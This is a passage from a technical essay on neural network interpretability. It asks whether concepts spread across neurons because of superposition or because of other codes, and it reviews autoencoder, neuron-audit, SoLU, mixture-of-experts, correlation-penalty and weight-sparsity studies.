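| Nonlinear features | A feature is a curve or region, not a direction | Scaling an activation changes its meaning, not just its strength |
| Compositional code | A concept is several simpler features occurring together | A detector built from the parts works on combinations it never saw |
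| Missed common meaning | A neuron tracks one property that the observer has not noticed | The proposed property predicts new examples |

### Features at an angle to the neurons

The rotated code for French and legal text, where two features share two neurons without interfering, is an example of the first cause. Training can leave such a code in place because sharing a neuron's nonlinearity does harm only when both features are active. If each is independently active on one token in 1,000, both are active on one in a million, so the pressure to separate them is weak enough that noise in training can outweigh it. Rarity also makes superposition worthwhile, so finding that rare features spread over several neurons does not favor either explanation.

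Neurons can also acquire several meanings by accident. Heap and colleagues mention work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on this incidental polysemanticity. Retraining the network from a different random start would not distinguish these cases from superposition, because chance largely determines which features share a neuron in both.

For some tasks, neurons at an angle are the natural solution. Suppose a layer has to multiply two numbers. A few ReLU neurons can approximate a square with straight segments, and

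$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}$$

so the layer can use some neurons that respond to $x+y$ and others that respond to $x-y$. A researcher who varies one number at a time will find neurons that fire when $x$ is large and also when $y$ is large, and may call them polysemantic. But the problem has only two dimensions, so there is no superposition. If one takes the sum and the difference as the features, the neurons aren't even misaligned.

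Researchers can test for unaligned features by looking for a rotation that separates them. If one exists, a dictionary with one entry per neuron should describe the activations as well as a larger one does. If the features are in superposition, no rotation can separate them all.

### Features that are not single directions

Suppose a layer places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle. Neighboring days are 51 degrees apart, so their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.62. A sparse autoencoder could find seven features in these two dimensions, which meets the definition of superposition, but the layer may represent a single circular quantity. If so, the days should appear around the circle in weekly order, whereas seven unrelated words packed into the same plane could appear in any order.

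The length of an activation can also affect what it represents. In the image classifier InceptionV1, scaling one layer's activations changed what later layers represented. If every feature is a direction, doubling an activation should only strengthen the same features.

Comparing a linear probe with a nonlinear one is less informative, because the nonlinear probe should do better if the feature is nonlinear but can also do better under superposition, as in the toy code with two features in one dimension. Linear probes and interventions along single directions work well in language models, so nonlinear features are probably not the main reason for spread.

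### Combinations counted as features

A layer could have 20 neurons for programming languages and 30 for topics, and activate one of each for every document. It could then distinguish 600 kinds of document. If we counted each combination, such as "Python code about astronomy", as a feature, we would find 600 features in 50 dimensions, even though every neuron has one meaning and none interferes with another.

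Researchers could test for a compositional code by holding out some combinations of concepts. For example, they could learn a direction for Python from documents on topics other than astronomy, and a direction for astronomy from programs in languages other than Python. In a compositional code, the sum of the two directions would detect Python programs about astronomy. If that combination had its own arbitrary direction, the two learned directions would not help find it.

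The individual neurons in a code need not mean anything. Sixteen on/off neurons have 65,536 possible patterns, enough to give each word in a vocabulary of 50,000 its own pattern. Each neuron would be on for about half the words, so it would look highly polysemantic. Yet a linear probe could detect any word exactly, using a weight of 1 on the neurons that are on in that word's pattern and −1 on the others.

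This dense code fails when it must represent two words at once. If the words' patterns add together and differ on eight neurons, up to 128 pairs of words give the same sum. Superposition, by contrast, still works when a few features are active together. Researchers can therefore tell the two apart by testing whether each concept can still be read when others are present.

### Neurons whose meanings turn out to be related

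Cammarata, who helped produce some of the early evidence for superposition, now argues in an essay that the field misread that evidence. The essay's main alternative is recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern during training and then adds patterns related to those it already detects. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In the finished neuron, the first and last triggers look unrelated, and the connection can be seen only by following the neuron through training.

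Cammarata also reinterprets the most famous polysemantic neuron, unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1. It responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, which both have a V shape. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, it also responds to bullet trains and pool-table corners, but rounded shapes suppress it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it does not fire for a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

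The pool table and the train are better evidence than the cats and cars, because a simple mixture of "cat" and "car" would not predict a response to either. But in a revision of 30 October, Cammarata clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common. The neuron could therefore respond more strongly to a cat than to an equally pointed object of another kind. Testing it on pointed and rounded versions of both would show how much of the response depends on shape.

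The essay also revisits a circuit that Cammarata, Olah and colleagues presented in *Zoom In* (2020). A car feature seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network had stored it there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the right form. Superposition is only useful if a later part of the network can recover the features, and finding neurons that respond to both cars and dogs does not show that it can.

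### The messy late layers of InceptionV1

InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers. Elhage and colleagues attributed this to the rarity of the features there, while Cammarata suggested that problems with the architecture made those layers "overflow" and that weak interpretability tools made the result look even less coherent.

To support this, Cammarata trained a version with the same size and training data but with architectural changes meant to help deep layers learn. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. The model also remained broadly interpretable across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars.

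Since neither the data nor the size changed, rare features and a shortage of neurons can't fully explain why the original layer was hard to interpret. However, the redesign doesn't show whether superposition was involved. The original design might have caused superposition, and the better design might have reduced it. Cammarata has more direct evidence from retraining the original architecture and following its least legible neurons. They expanded to cover concepts that Cammarata considers reasonable and adjacent, not unrelated ones. This evidence depends on a judgment about which concepts are adjacent.

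Comparing networks of different sizes also tests the two explanations against each other. If superposition were common, we would expect some small networks to combine unrelated rare features. Cammarata reports that they combined similar features instead. But networks in the toy model could also drop rare features altogether, and someone inspecting the remaining neurons would not notice what was missing. A stricter comparison would start from a list of rare visual concepts and check which ones each network can still detect.

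The result removes much of InceptionV1's support for the idea that superposition grows with depth. It is less informative about transformers, whose residual stream already gives every layer a direct path to the output. If late transformer layers look more mixed, researchers still have to determine whether the neurons are more mixed or just harder to describe with the same tools.

### Audits of language-model neurons

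In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. If we count only strong activations, closer to 97% seem not to be arbitrary mixtures, although this figure comes from small samples. Cammarata notes that the share with one job depends on layer depth, how we treat weak activations, and what we count as a single thing. We therefore can't tell from a figure for the whole model whether neurons become more mixed in later layers.

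Poor tools can make a neuron with a simple role look polysemantic. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. An automated tool assigned it several unrelated roles, but in many of the passages behind those assignments, the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the earlier text.

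A second audit suggests that better tools and a new approach can change the result substantially. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata has now used modern AI tools to examine a random sample of 500 and estimates that about 70% have one main meaning. The random error for a sample of this size is about four percentage points either way. Both figures are for the same model, so architecture and size cannot explain the difference.

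But the two percentages measure different things. The 1.7% is the share of neurons for which a short explanation from GPT-4 captured more than half of the variance in activation. A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail this test, for example if its description identifies the right passages but not how strongly the neuron fires on them. So some of the increase comes from the change of criterion.

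### What counts as one meaning

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he called the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also worries that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does, and points out that researchers must explain how neurons work together. These last two concerns would remain even if every neuron had one obvious meaning.

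The disagreement about definitions is hard to settle because researchers use several at once. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria for a unit with a single meaning:

- It fires on a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects a particular concept.
- It has a short description.
- It plays one causal role.
- It cannot be split into smaller components.

A neuron can meet one of these and fail another. The "John" neuron, for example, has incoherent inputs but promotes the same name for each of them. The V-shape neuron has a short description, but it does not reliably detect cats.

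Recursive generalization adds another criterion, a connected history. This is easier to meet than the other five, because a long enough chain of associations can join almost any two concepts. "Iy" and "do it yourself" are only two steps apart, but nobody has set a limit on how many steps can separate two concepts that still count as one meaning.

An observer may also invent a connection after seeing what a neuron responds to. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an article about Cammarata's essay, imagines a neuron that fires for sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, among other things. All of them are produced in Italy. An observer could miss a real regularity like this one, but someone determined to find a regularity could easily invent one. If the Italian explanation is right, the neuron should respond to Italian products that were not on the list and ignore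 kiwifruit from New Zealand.

Audits need a similar control. Researchers could combine the strongest examples from two unrelated neurons and present them to the auditors as if they came from a single neuron. If the auditors assigned one main function to many of these artificial mixtures, the 90% figure would mean little. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test that figure.

Cammarata partly anticipates the dispute by treating neurons less as names for things than as "control flow", which lets some signals through and blocks others. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Cammarata calling monosemanticity "almost the wrong question". Tigges and colleagues make a narrower claim in the essay's technical companion. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and argue only that a neuron's important activations serve a few functions.

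The reason several meanings share a neuron matters more for identifying the cause of spread than the number of meanings. If they share it because they call for the same response, later layers don't need to separate them. Under superposition, later layers must use other neurons to separate them.

### More features than neurons

The best-known evidence for superposition comes from sparse autoencoders. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues decomposed the activations of a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. The neurons were much harder to interpret than the features. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on the study's rubric, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

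Templeton and colleagues later trained dictionaries of up to 34 million entries on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, so their results concern how the model stores features, not how many features its neurons compute.

If the model used all 4,000 features separately, it would have to represent them in superposition. But the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, and the training method can favor entries that combine several features. In the layer with 20 neurons for programming languages and 30 for topics, Python code about astronomy gives the value 1 on two neurons. An autoencoder can describe it with two entries of strength 1, or with one entry that points midway between the two neurons. The single entry needs a strength of

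$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$$

Both descriptions are exact, but the combined entry has a lower penalty. If training penalizes the sum of the strengths, the penalty is 2 for the two separate entries and only 1.41 for the combined one. If it penalizes the number of active entries, the penalties are 2 and 1. With a large enough dictionary, the autoencoder can therefore lower its penalty by learning 600 readable entries for a layer with 50 neurons and no superposition.

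A count of interpretable entries is thus weak evidence on its own. The evidence is stronger if the count stops growing as the dictionary gets larger, and if removing one entry changes the model's behavior in a way that removing its simpler parts would not. The held-out combinations described above would also help, because they show whether an entry is more than the sum of parts the layer already represents.

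Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a well-trained transformer, but not among its neurons. One reason is that VPD, a Goodfire method that decomposes a model's weights instead of its activations, yielded fewer active components than neurons in the feed-forward layers. If each neuron helped compute many separate features, one would expect more components than neurons.

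Linsefors also argues that the residual stream has much more need for compression, that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. Hänni and colleagues proved that a network can correct such errors, but not that training finds this solution. The count of components is more direct evidence, but a method that misses or merges rarely used components would undercount the ones for which superposition should be most useful.

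Gurnee and colleagues also argue indirectly for superposition, on the grounds that GPT-3 probably stores information about more people than it has neurons. This argument, too, depends on what counts as a feature. A model could connect Austin with Texas through neurons for Texas, state capitals and city names, without a separate feature for the fact. A model could therefore store more facts than it has features.

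### Autoencoders on random transformers

Autoencoders also find readable features in models that have learned nothing, which further challenges feature counts. Heap and colleagues randomized Pythia models in three ways. They replaced every weight matrix with noise of the same mean and variance, did the same but kept the trained embeddings, or used the weights from before training. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred.

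For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 entries and had a language model explain them. The same model then used each explanation to judge whether marked tokens activated the entry. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomized models overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the randomized versions scored relatively low, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' finding that such scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

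Heap and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that the input is already in superposition and random layers largely preserve it. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and the residual stream of the 6.9-billion-parameter model has 4,096 dimensions, so token vectors outnumber dimensions by about 12 to 1 before the first layer. An autoencoder can find entries for individual words in this stream even if the layers are untrained.

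The other explanation is that random layers strengthen or even create sparse structure. Heap and colleagues expect activations that start as Gaussian noise to become less Gaussian as they pass through the layers, which would make them easier to describe with a few entries. They illustrate both possibilities with toy models. In one, they compress three sparse features into two dimensions, pass the result through a random network with eight hidden units, and map it back to three. They don't settle which explanation is right for transformers.

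The control suggests that the input plays a large role, since the readable entries disappeared when words had no consistent vectors. Results from chess support the same conclusion. Heap and colleagues cite Karvonen and colleagues (2024), who found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in the data. A word such as "serendipitous" is rare and meaningful, but a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

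The random-transformer result doesn't rule out superposition. If the first explanation is correct, random models do have it, but they get it from their inputs instead of learning it. The result does undermine the inference that a layer computes thousands of features because an autoencoder found thousands of readable ones. To compare layers, researchers should train the same autoencoder on a randomized model at each depth and look for features that appear only in the trained one. Heap and colleagues found that entries became less tied to single tokens with depth, but only in the trained model. This suggests that later features are more abstract, but not that there are more of them.

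### Automatic scores for vision neurons

Comparing polysemanticity across thousands of neurons requires an automatic score. For a vision model, one could take the images that activate a neuron most strongly, group them by similarity, and give a high score if the groups are clearly separate and have different names, such as "cat" and "car". Unit 4e:55 would score highly whether it detects V shapes or mixes two unrelated objects, because the images being scored are the same in both cases.

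A rise in this kind of score from early to late layers would also be hard to interpret. An early neuron that detects edges may respond to cats, cars and buildings, but the image patches that activate it most may not form groups that are easy to name, so it scores low. Later neurons respond to parts of objects, which are easier to group and name. The score could therefore rise even if later neurons mix no more unrelated concepts than early ones.

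Researchers could improve the score by testing whether each neuron's groups share a meaning. For each neuron, they would propose a property that all the groups share, then generate new images that have the property but contain none of the named objects. A neuron with one broad meaning should respond to these images, unlike one that mixes unrelated objects. If the score rose with depth only among neurons that did not respond, that would be much better evidence that later neurons mix unrelated concepts.

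### Which trends with depth would point to superposition

Interference between unrelated features would be the strongest evidence of superposition, because it requires their directions to overlap. Features at right angles do not interfere, even when each is spread across many neurons.

Compositional codes also produce overlap, but the amount depends on how many parts the concepts share. "Python code about astronomy" and "Python code about law" share one of their two parts, so their directions overlap by 0.5. "Python code about astronomy" and "Java code about law" share neither part and do not overlap. Under superposition, even unrelated features can overlap, especially if they are rare and seldom occur together. Measuring overlap without checking whether the concepts are related would therefore confuse the two cases.

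| What rises from early to late layers | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Neurons that a probe needs for each concept | More spread, from any cause |
| Neurons that seem to have several meanings | More mixing, broader meanings or worse descriptions |
| Readable autoencoder entries per neuron | More distinguishable patterns, including combinations |
| Interference between unrelated features that the model uses | More superposition |

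To attribute the last trend to the theory, researchers would also have to show, using frequencies measured in text, that later layers contain rarer features. They should also check that a later component reads the overlapping features and suppresses the errors, as happens in the toy networks. Cammarata found this missing from the car circuit. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases, which suggests that at least one form of interference is uncommon.

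The compound-word neurons in Gurnee and colleagues' study are among the better candidates for superposition in a language model. Each neuron responds to several apparently unrelated phrases, and only a combination of neurons identifies a particular phrase. The phrases could still share a meaning that nobody has noticed, and the study did not establish that later layers use the combination. These neurons are in early layers, so if they are in superposition, they are evidence against superposition simply increasing with depth.

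Oskin's late-layer operators are a weaker candidate for superposition, because the residual stream has enough dimensions to hold all of them at right angles. A rotated code, or perhaps a compositional one, could also spread each operator over many units. To attribute the spread to superposition, we would need evidence that the late layers contain other features that overlap with the operators, and that this overlap affects the model's predictions.

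## Changing the training to see whether the spread changes

Researchers can also test why concepts spread by changing how they build or train a model and checking whether the spread changes as superposition or another explanation predicts. If concepts spread because features outnumber neurons, a model whose features cannot share neurons has to drop some of them, so its loss should rise unless it gets more neurons. If the spread consists of copies, or of features that lie at an angle to the neuron axes, it can be removed with little increase in loss.

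| Cause of the spread | Penalize it, same number of neurons | Add neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Loss rises | Features share less |
| Redundant copies | Loss barely changes | Little change, or more copies |
| Unaligned features | Loss barely changes | Little change |

A rise in loss is hard to interpret, because a new penalty or activation function can also make training harder. A fall in spread shows that the spread was avoidable, as with Cammarata's redesigned InceptionV1, but not what caused it in the original network.

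### Penalizing units that are active together

Oskin tried this on the set-operator model, reasoning that shared building blocks make units correlate. For example, if the model uses one "royalty" feature for both "king" and "queen", that feature is active whenever either concept is. A penalty on correlation should therefore discourage sharing. For a layer with $C$ operands $v_i$, the penalty is

$$\frac{2\lambda_d}{C(C-1)}\sum_{i<j}\rho_{ij}^2$$

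where $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between operands $i$ and $j$, and $\lambda_d$ sets the strength of the penalty. Oskin added this term and left the rest of the training unchanged.

The experiment tracked two kinds of connection, a concept's readers and a unit's inputs. The readers are the later units whose input weights align with the concept's direction. The inputs are the tokens, earlier concepts and attention directions needed to reconstruct what the unit responds to.

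| Penalty strength $\lambda_d$ | Mean correlation (absolute) | Readers per concept | Inputs per unit | Clear detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 20.8 | 2.2 | 79% |
| 0.001 | 0.11 | 7.6 | 1.2 | 71% |
| 0.003 | 0.09 | 7.7 | 1.2 | 70% |
| 0.03 | 0.05 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 63% |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 2.7 | 9.4 | 52% |
| 1 | 0.016 | 1.4 | 14.9 | 62% |

The maximum number of readers for any concept fell from 1,200 without the penalty to 46 at the strongest setting. The strongest penalty did not reduce accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Accuracy was 0.239 with it and 0.232 without it, but these are single runs, so the small gain could be chance.

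The weakest penalty removed most of the correlation and almost two thirds of the readers, and left units with fewer inputs than before. The number of inputs rose above its original level only when the penalty was 30 times stronger. Oskin describes the result as a trade of many readers for many inputs, but the loss of readers came at a much weaker penalty than the gain in inputs.

Part of the high initial correlation may come from the intersection units' dominant pattern rather than from useful sharing. The predictions at layer 10 hardly depended on this pattern. If a common signal supplies half of each operand's variance, any two operands have a correlation of about 0.5. The penalty may have started by removing the dominant pattern, which would explain why its initial effect did not hurt performance.

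### One unit instead of 562

The penalty made concepts much easier to edit. Oskin edits a unit by adding a multiple of a word's vector to the unit's output vector, so the unit promotes that word whenever it is active. Oskin measures the side effects by how much the model's predictions change where the unit is inactive, using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

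Without the penalty, changing a concept meant editing a group (median size 562) of units that were active together. The side effects grew from 0.002 to 0.014 as the edits got stronger. With the strongest penalty, Oskin edited one unit per concept, and the side effects stayed near 0.0001 at every edit strength.

The group's fall from 562 units to 1 is partly a result of the method. The group consists of units that are active together, which is what the penalty discourages, so it would shrink even if other units still carried part of the concept. One could check for this by removing the remaining unit and testing whether a probe can still detect the concept in the rest of the layer.

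The original model also had some units that were easy to edit. In a separate test of single units, its most decisive units had a median side effect of 0.000045, lower than the typical 0.0005 in the model with the penalty. The penalty removed the units with large side effects, which reached about 0.1 in the original model but never exceeded about 0.003 in the new one.

### Why the concepts did not become compact

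Oskin says that, despite the single-unit edits, the penalty spread each distributed concept wider instead of compacting it. An edit can require changing only one unit even when that unit draws on many inputs. When units cannot share building blocks, each has to assemble its concept separately, from about 15 inputs instead of 2.

The formula also gives a reason not to expect compact concepts. Take the rotated code in which two neurons represent French ($F$) and legal text ($L$):

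$$h_1 = 0.71\,(F + L), \qquad h_2 = 0.71\,(F - L)$$

If $F$ and $L$ are independent and equally variable, then

$$\text{cov}(h_1, h_2) = 0.5\,\big(\text{var}(F) - \text{var}(L)\big) = 0$$

Both concepts are distributed, but the penalty is zero, the same as if each had its own neuron. Two exact copies have a correlation of 1 and get the maximum penalty. The penalty therefore discourages copies but has no direct effect on this kind of distribution.

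It can even favor distribution. Suppose French and legal text have equal variance but tend to occur together, with a correlation of 0.2. Giving each concept its own neuron is now penalized, but the rotated code is not, because the covariance above is still zero. To concentrate a concept in fewer units, training would need a term that rewards using fewer units for it, which Oskin leaves to future work.

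The experiment is evidence of redundancy in the original model. If a model can lose hundreds of co-active units per concept without getting worse, it was probably not short of room, so the result does not support superposition. It doesn't settle the question of depth either, because the numbers of readers and inputs are averages over the whole model and Oskin did not repeat the rank test with the penalty. The penalty could also have a drawback that the quality tests missed, since shared building blocks may help a model combine familiar concepts in new ways, and Oskin did not test this.

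### Contributors to one predicted word

Oskin also counted the components that contribute to a single prediction, the word "than" after "The cat is much bigger". Each feed-forward unit and attention head gets credit for how much its output directly raises the score of "than".

| Model | Effective number of contributors |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GELU | about 1,200 |
| Set-operator, no penalty | about 31 |
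| Set-operator, strongest penalty | about 15 |

Most of the reduction came from the set operators and the training that makes them decisive, before the correlation penalty was applied. The penalty only halved the number, but it also changed which components mattered. An attention head that reads "bigger" accounted for most of the effect until the penalty was added, when two feed-forward units joined it among the largest contributors. One unit responds to words such as "longer" and "more", the other to "more", "less" and "weaker".

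The 1,200 contributors in the GELU model don't establish superposition, though Oskin takes their number as a measurement of it. A thousand neurons could contribute to "than" because each holds a copy, because each responds to a different meaningful clue, or because they share features. The example also favors short lists of contributors. In the set-operator model, credit for continuing "They will never" with "not" or "be" was spread over hundreds of components.

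### Softmax linear units

An earlier attempt to make features line up with neurons changed the activation function. In 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues, in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced GELU with

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_j = x_j\,\frac{e^{x_j}}{\sum_i e^{x_i}}$$

The fraction is close to 1 for a value much larger than all the others, and small for a value that many others equal. Suppose a layer has eight neurons. If a feature has the value 4 on one neuron and 0 on the rest, SoLU reduces the 4 to 3.5. If the feature instead has the value 2 on four neurons and 0 on the rest, the input vector has the same length, but SoLU reduces each 2 to 0.44, so a distributed feature loses most of its strength.

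The change made neurons seem much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after SoLU eliminated this loss in performance. Elhage and colleagues then had human raters look at the text that activated each neuron most strongly, without knowing which model the neuron came from. A neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

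In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60% of neurons passed with SoLU and 35% without it. In a 64-layer model, the figures were 42% and 33%. Each figure comes from only 60 neurons, so the nine-point difference in the larger model could easily be chance. The comparison is between whole models of different sizes, not between early and late layers of one model.

Their observations about individual layers are informal. Early neurons often responded to words split over several tokens, middle neurons to abstract properties, such as whether a number was a count of people, and late neurons helped write words token by token. One late neuron, for example, was active on "st" and promoted "rag", as in "stragglers". The improvement seemed especially large in early layers, where the group had made almost no progress with ordinary models. If anything, this suggests that the early layers of ordinary models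 are the hardest to read neuron by neuron, which does not fit a simple increase in spread with depth.

The LayerNorm also allowed some features to stay hidden. It rescales the whole layer's output, so both vectors in the eight-neuron example have the same length afterwards. A distributed feature can therefore look negligible just after SoLU and still have a large effect on the next step. To look for hidden features, a researcher classified about 1,000 activations of a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Far more of its weak activations were on unrelated text after the LayerNorm than before it. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researcher knew which activations came from before the LayerNorm and which came from after.

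Elhage and colleagues considered the results moderate evidence for superposition, because performance fell when SoLU suppressed distributed features and recovered when the LayerNorm let them through again. But they had added the LayerNorm to fix the scale of the activations and make training easier, and those effects could also explain the recovery. They have since become more pessimistic about their measure of interpretability, because a neuron whose strongest activations share one meaning can have other meanings when it is less active.

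### Sending tokens to different experts

Mixture-of-experts models offer a less direct test because their designers choose the architecture for efficiency. Each expert processes only some of the tokens, so it may have fewer features to represent and less need to share neurons. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared experts with dense layers in 12 models. They used k-sparse probes with 1 to 64 neurons on 58 concepts from grammar, LaTeX, code and natural-language text.

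Probes that used a single neuron ($k = 1$) often did almost as well on experts as larger probes did, and the experts' advantage over dense layers was greatest with these single-neuron probes. Probes also did better on models that sent each token to a smaller share of their experts. Total size doesn't seem to explain the difference between experts and dense layers. Probes did better on OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion per token, than on the dense OLMo model with 7 billion.

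However, the probes on experts had an easier task. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it, so the router had already done part of the sorting. Routing can also change how common a concept is. The datasets had equal numbers of positive and negative examples before routing, but if 90% of the tokens that reach an expert have the concept, flagging every token gives an F1 score of 0.95. Unless the examples are rebalanced after routing, some experts could score well without a neuron for the concept.

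For each concept, the study also reports the best expert in the best layer, which gives a mixture-of-experts model many more chances to score well. One expert may detect French perfectly on the tokens routed to it, while other experts use different neurons for the rest of the French text. French would then still involve many neurons across the whole layer.

The result is in the direction that superposition predicts, but it could also arise because each expert sees less varied text. It doesn't distinguish superposition from redundancy, and because the analysis keeps only the best layer, it doesn't show how the number of neurons changes with depth. Herbst and colleagues do give layer-by-layer results for the outputs of whole experts. In OLMoE, experts in late layers promoted much more distinctive sets of words than those in middle layers, but this doesn't show how many neurons an expert uses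 for each concept.

### Removing most of the weights

Researchers can also limit the connections. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code and kept only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few residual coordinates, so spreading a concept uses up scarce connections.

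For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest part of the model that could do the task with every other part fixed at its average value. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Its circuit used two neurons in the first feed-forward layer, one for the presence of a quotation mark and one for its type, and an attention head that carried the type to the end of the string.

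The sparse models' circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on ordinary text. Part of this difference follows from the constraint itself, because Gao and colleagues measure size mainly by the number of connections, and a sparse model has fewer connections for any given set of neurons. In a replication, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) counted nodes instead and found smaller circuits in the sparse models on two language tasks but a less consistent advantage on a third.

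Drori also found that the search can produce circuits that the model does not use. In a nonsense task, the model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to have learned the task. In other circuits, a node had one meaning in the full model and another once the rest of the model was removed. Drori attributes these failures to the search method rather than sparse training, but they make circuit size an unreliable measure of how widely a concept is spread.

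In a later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided choosing tasks by examining single weights. They removed one feed-forward weight at a time and had a language model propose a rule for where the predictions changed. They then tested the rule in two ways, first by restoring the weight only where the rule applied, then by restoring it only where the rule did not apply. For a rule to count as good, restoring the weight had to undo at least 75% of the damage in the first test and at most 25% in the second, and the rule could apply to no more than half of the text.

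On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights in the model from Gao and colleagues reliably met this standard, as did 9.6% in a sparse model trained on simple stories and 1.5% in a dense model of the same design. Individual weights in the dense model usually had much smaller effects, which is expected if it spreads each computation over more weights. But the percentages combine all the feed-forward layers, and a weight can have a small effect either because other weights duplicate it or because it performs only part of a computation.

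Gao and colleagues separated these explanations in one case. Two attention layers wrote the nesting depth of a list to the same residual coordinate. Removing the second layer's contribution raised the loss by 0.004 nats, but replacing it with a scaled version of the first layer's raised the loss by only 0.0007. The second layer was therefore mostly repeating the first, and the coordinate probably did not carry a separate concept that needed both layers. The same substitution could help distinguish copies from distributed codes in ordinary models.

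The sparse models also give some indirect support to superposition. Widening a model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights lowered its loss and made its circuits smaller, as expected if concepts share units less when there are more units. But a wider model also has more ways to arrange its connections, which could explain the improvement on its own. In complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other work, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may always be useful, or that the models were still too narrow. They report results by task, so we can't tell from them whether the remaining spread grows with depth.

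Making a model sparser at a fixed size reduces its capability, and a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense one of similar ability. The extra computation is partly due to current chips handling scattered nonzero weights inefficiently, so it does not measure how much a dense model gains from superposition.

To test capacity more directly, researchers could train ordinary models that differ only in the number of neurons per feed-forward layer, then measure how much unrelated features overlap in each layer. They could also keep the architecture the same and make selected phrases rarer in the training text. If superposition causes the spread, wider layers should have less overlap, and a phrase that becomes rarer should share more of its neurons with unrelated phrases, as long as the model still represents it.
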